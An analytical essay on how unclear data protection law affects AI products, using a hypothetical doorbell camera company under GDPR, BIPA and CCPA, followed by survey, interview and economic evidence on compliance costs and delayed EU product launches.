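Suppose a Berlin company with 20 employees and annual revenue of €5 million sells a doorbell camera in Germany, Illinois and California. The camera records silent video of everyone who approaches. The company's server computes a template of each face and compares it with the templates of people the owner has labelled. It then sends the clip, but not the template, to an outside vendor, whose language model returns a summary such as "A courier left a parcel."

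In Germany, the camera company can't rely on the owner's household exemption, but it is less clear whether the company is a controller or a processor. The company chose what the camera measures and how long the server keeps the templates. Those are a controller's decisions, so an authority would probably treat it as a joint controller with the owner, or as the only controller if the owner is exempt. The company could argue that it is a processor because it only stores clips for the owner, who decided to film the door.

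The vendor is a processor as long as it only writes summaries on instruction. The GDPR requires a contract at each link in the processing chain. If the camera company is itself a processor, it needs the controller's authorisation to use the vendor, must impose the same data protection duties on it, and stays liable to the controller if the vendor fails to meet them. The vendor may also rent servers from a cloud company. In October 2024 the EDPB advised that a controller should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available. A company with 20 employees can't negotiate much of this with a large AI vendor and usually accepts its standard contract, but the EDPB doesn't regard weak bargaining power as an excuse for unlawful terms.

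Illinois's biometric law, BIPA, doesn't distinguish controllers from processors. It applies to any private entity that collects a face scan, including an individual, so a visitor could arguably sue the owner too. California's CCPA probably doesn't apply to the camera company. It covers businesses with annual revenue above $26.625 million, those that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing it.

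The roles change if the vendor also trains its own models on the clips. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that sets its own purpose for using data becomes a controller for that use. The vendor then needs a legal basis for the training, and the camera company needs one for handing over the clips. Both might try legitimate interests, but a courier would be unlikely to expect footage of them to be used for training. In California, a vendor may use the clips to improve the service it provides to the camera company, but training a model for other customers probably goes too far. If the vendor gave a discount in return for the clips, the transfer could count as a sale. In Illinois, the dispute would be about whether a clip is biometric data before anyone measures the faces in it, because BIPA excludes photographs.

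The camera company can avoid most of these questions by choosing a vendor that doesn't train on its customers' data. Since March 2023, for example, OpenAI has not trained by default on data sent through its API.

Visitors' faces remain a legal problem whichever vendor the company chooses. To recognise people in Germany, the company needs an exception from the prohibition on processing special category data, and explicit consent is the only realistic one. The owner's sister can consent when the owner labels her, but the camera scans the courier before anyone can ask him. The EDPB concluded in its guidelines on video devices that a hotel would need consent from every guest it scans, even if it only wants to recognise the important ones. Illinois requires a written release before the scan, although a court there could follow the *Zellmer* ruling and not apply this requirement to strangers whom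 the system can't identify. California generally requires notice instead of consent.

A courier who wants a clip deleted has to help the company find it, for example by giving the address and time. The company could instead search by matching the courier's photograph, but that would mean computing another template. Once the company finds the clip, it must delete its own copy and tell the vendor to do the same. If the vendor has already trained a model on the clip, the courier's rights over the model depend on whether it still contains the courier's personal data, which may be impossible to establish.

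In the table below, the California answers after the first row assume that the company has grown enough for the CCPA to apply.

| Question | Germany | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Settled: the company has its own duties. Arguable: as controller or processor | Settled: the company. Arguable: the owner too | Settled: the company is too small for the CCPA |
| What if the vendor trains on the clips? | Settled: it becomes a controller. Arguable: its legal basis | Arguable: whether clips are biometric data | Arguable: whether the transfer is a sale |
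| What do visitors' faces require? | Settled: explicit consent or another exception | Settled: a written release from people the system can identify. Arguable: from strangers | Settled: notice |
| Must the company delete clips and templates? | Settled: yes, on a valid request | Settled: templates, when their purpose ends or within three years of the last contact | Arguable: whether filming someone collects data "from" them |
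| Must the vendor change a trained model? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The greatest obstacle to selling the product in Germany, the need for consent from everyone the camera scans, is one of the settled answers.

### What 10,000 visitors could cost

Suppose the company sells 500 cameras in each place, and each camera scans 20 different visitors a year. That makes 10,000 people in each place.

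Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) allows damages of up to $1,000 per person for negligence and $5,000 for recklessness. Claims by 10,000 people could therefore reach $10 million for negligence or $50 million for recklessness, though courts can award less.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in November 2024, in a case about data scraped from Facebook, that €100 could be suitable compensation for a mere loss of control over data. At that rate the visitors could claim €1 million, but they would first have to learn that the camera had scanned them. The company might also face a fine. The legal maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Here 4% is only €200,000, so the €20 million limit applies. Under the EDPB's guidelines on fines, the calculation for a serious infringement starts at 20% to 100% of the maximum. For a company with a turnover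 of €2 million to €10 million, authorities may reduce that starting amount to between 0.3% and 2% of its value, which gives €12,000 to €400,000 before they consider the details of the case.

The company has no exposure under the CCPA at this size. But if it sold 5,000 cameras in California and let a vendor train on the clips in return for a discount, it could count as selling the personal information of 100,000 people. That would bring it under the act regardless of its revenue.

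The cost of not knowing the law differs from all of these sums. To estimate it for Illinois, suppose the feature would earn the company $400,000 there, and its lawyer sees a 50% chance that BIPA covers strangers' templates. Launching would bring an expected loss of $4.6 million ($400,000 − 0.5 × $10 million), so the company leaves the feature out and earns nothing. If a court had already settled the question, the company would launch only if the answer was favourable, for an expected profit of $200,000 (0.5 × $400,000). The uncertainty therefore costs it $200,000. It would lose the other $200,000 of expected profit even if the law were clear, because there is a 50% chance that the law forbids the feature.

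### What companies report in surveys

The largest set of answers on legal obstacles to AI comes from surveys that national statistical offices run for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In Luxembourg's version, STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), companies that don't use AI say whether they have ever considered using it. Companies that have considered it then answer yes or no to each of eight possible reasons for not using it, including "Concerns regarding violation of data protection and privacy" and "Lack of clarity about the legal consequences".

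In 2025, 53.6% of EU companies that had considered AI but decided against it cited unclear legal consequences, and 52.7% cited data protection, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article from the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. More of them, 70.3%, said they lacked expertise.

These percentages describe only the 11.1% of EU companies with ten or more employees that had considered AI but didn't use it, so about 6% of all companies cited each legal reason. Another 20% used AI, and roughly 69% had never considered it. This last group skips the question about whether AI is useful, so a low share of all companies calling it useless doesn't show that most see its value. Markeviciute (2026) makes that inference about medium-sized companies in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, based on a share of only about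 2%.

The survey's wording also limits what it can show. STATEC illustrates "legal consequences" with liability for damage caused by AI, which mostly falls under other laws. A company worried about violating data protection law may know exactly what the law requires but doubt that it can comply. The form is mainly for IT managers, who may not know whether their company finds a rule unclear or simply dislikes it. Companies that already use AI also skip the question, even if they dropped a second project for legal reasons.

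*Data Protection in the German Economy* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, reports a telephone survey of 603 German companies with at least 20 employees, carried out in July and August 2025. Companies could choose several answers to the question "What are the biggest challenges in implementing data protection regulations such as the GDPR". Of these companies, 82% chose uncertainty about the GDPR's exact requirements, up from 76% in 2024. Inconsistent interpretation within the EU was a challenge for 54%, and inconsistent interpretation within Germany for 37%. DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of commerce, also complains of undefined legal terms and differing interpretations.

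When Bitkom asked German companies what took the most effort under the GDPR, 73% chose documentation and 69% technical implementation, both known duties, while 57% chose clarifying the law. Many of these companies would still have a lot of work to do even if the GDPR were perfectly clear.

In the same survey, 54% agreed that data protection hindered the use of AI in their company, but 58% agreed that it created legal certainty for developing AI applications, so at least 12% agreed with both statements. Bitkom campaigns for changes to the GDPR, and most of the statements it offered were critical, which may have encouraged critical answers. Its time series (Bitkom, 2026) also shows that the share of companies saying the GDPR complicates their business processes rose from 25% in 2016 to 81% in 2025. Legislators barely changed the text in those years, so the increase must have another cause,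 such as experience with the law, new guidance or new technology.

### What developers say

Interviews can show where engineers get stuck, but not how much it costs. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers from 12 European countries between June and August 2024, with some funding from Google. When discussing how to improve privacy in AI, 14 raised regulations, standards or guidelines. One wanted clear advice on "what is okay, what is not okay". Another wanted an "AI equivalent of GDPR", which isn't a complaint that the GDPR is too vague. The EU was completing the AI Act at the time, so the developers' uncertainty wasn't only about data protection.

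Some of the uncertainty was technical. The 25 developers gave 23 different rankings when asked to order five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. The camera company couldn't learn from a clearer statute whether to worry more about its vendor memorising clips or about an employee copying them.

Somebody also has to translate the law into engineering tasks. *From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, based on interviews with 16 privacy professionals, which found that staff who understand both law and software are critical for this. A large company can hire such people, but a company of 20 may have to pay an outside lawyer who has never seen its code. The paper's own survey of 156 US developers in mid-2020 found that those who considered the GDPR more important also reported more privacy practices, partly because of what they thought their company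 expected. The survey recorded everything at one time, so it can't establish that the GDPR led to more privacy practices.

Research on device makers is older and deals more with security. *White Noise from the White Goods?* (2018) draws on interviews with lawyers and technologists, and the technologists often treated security as a more legitimate concern than privacy. Most interviewees in *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021), a study of smart-home security, said that competing standards made compliance harder. More specific wording in the GDPR wouldn't have removed that difficulty, because it comes from standards that impose different duties.

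### What economists have measured

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that EU companies responded to the GDPR by reducing their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to comparable US companies. The study used records from a global cloud computing provider, which NBER's summary, *Firm Responses to the EU’s Data Privacy Requirements*, describes as monthly data from 2015 to 2021 on storage, computation and the prices companies paid.

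From this behaviour, Demirer and colleagues inferred that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% increase in the cost of data. Total production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a fairly small input to production. For a company with annual costs of €4 million, that would be an increase of €4,000 to €24,000. A company that sells smart cameras, though, probably depends on data more than most.

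An earlier version of this estimate became a standard argument for reform. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, cited the study by Demirer and colleagues in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, writing that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU companies compared with their US peers. People who quote the 20% as the price of regulation often leave out the much smaller effect on production costs.

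The figure doesn't measure legal uncertainty either. One company may have deleted old records because the GDPR clearly forbade keeping them, and another because it wasn't sure whether the law allowed it to keep them. The two look the same in cloud records. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Studies of investment and app development have the same limits. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to the United States after the GDPR began to apply, and a 2018 version of their paper put the drop in deals at 17.6%. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of available apps and halved the launch of new ones. Some developers may have left because they found the law too hard to interpret, and others because they understood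 that it forbade their way of making money.

*A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), reports that the Commission expects the package to save at least €1 billion a year in administrative costs. This estimate is no better as a measure of what uncertainty costs, because it includes savings from changes to the AI Act and to the reporting of security incidents.

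A better way to estimate the cost of having a GDPR that does not mention AI would be to compare investment before and after an authority settled a particular question, for example when the EDPB accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for AI training in December 2024. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies also point to products that Europeans received late or not at all. In four well-known cases, the company and the regulator gave different explanations.

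| Product | Delay in the EU | Company's reason | Regulator's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Dating | Eight months, to October 2020 | It needed more time to prepare the product | Ireland's data protection authority complained of short notice and missing documents on the impact assessment |
| Google's chatbot Bard | One month after the planned date, to July 2023 | It wanted to consult experts and regulators first | The Irish authority had not received an impact assessment |
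| Meta's social network Threads | Five months after the US launch, to December 2023 | Laws due to apply in 2024 were complex to comply with | The Irish authority had not blocked the launch |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Five months after the US launch, to March 2025 | Duties to work with rivals' products could weaken privacy and security | The EU's competition commissioner called the delay an open admission that Apple was restricting competition |

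The GDPR expressly requires companies to assess high-risk processing before it begins, and Facebook and Google were late in doing so. Adding the words "artificial intelligence" to the regulation would not have made Google complete its assessment any sooner. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, and Meta mainly cited the same act in its explanation for Threads.

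Another of Meta's decisions is better evidence that uncertainty can keep products off the market. In July 2024, weeks after pausing its AI training on Europeans' posts, the company said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". Meta could not know then on what terms the Irish authority would let it train. But it was also lobbying for looser rules, so it had a reason to publicise the decision.

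### Unclear rules and unwelcome ones

Defenders of general wording reply that it saves companies money by letting them choose how to comply. The camera company could blur faces before sending clips to its vendor, because the model can report a parcel without the courier's face. It could also drop face recognition in Germany and keep the summaries. If a cheaper safeguard appears next year, the company can adopt it without waiting for an amendment. A statute written for today's doorbells might have required a consent screen that many of them don't have.

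They also suspect that some companies call a rule unclear when they just don't like it. The example partly supports this. If the camera company told a survey that German law on visitors' faces was uncertain, it would be describing a rule it could look up. One interviewee in *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* rejected this kind of special pleading: "just because it's a small IoT device doesn't make it anything special".

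Companies can evidently learn to apply a general law. According to Bitkom's *10 Jahre DS-GVO* (2026), 71% of German companies have largely implemented the GDPR, compared with 7% in early 2018. AI use has also grown quickly under it. Statistik Austria (2026) reports that the share of EU companies using AI rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, and in Estonia from 3% to 23%. In Romania it was still about 5% in 2025, although the same regulation applies there. Any differences in how national authorities interpret the GDPR are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* puts more weight on scarce capital and skills. Most German companies in Bitkom's survey said data protection hindered their use of AI, but Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) reports that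 37% of companies in Germany were using it by 2026.

Clear instructions don't guarantee compliance either. Ayalon and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 30 professional developers had explicit privacy prompts and could consult a privacy expert, but most of their work didn't comply with the GDPR. The developers may have found the task hard or given it a low priority, but they had more help than most small companies can afford.

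The defence is weakest for trained models, because a developer can't look up whether its own model contains personal data. The camera company can at least check the rule on faces and choose a vendor that doesn't train on its clips. New legislation might not help much. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė warn that several Digital Omnibus amendments, including the new test for personal data, depend so much on context that they could reduce unnecessary compliance work in some settings while creating new legal uncertainty.
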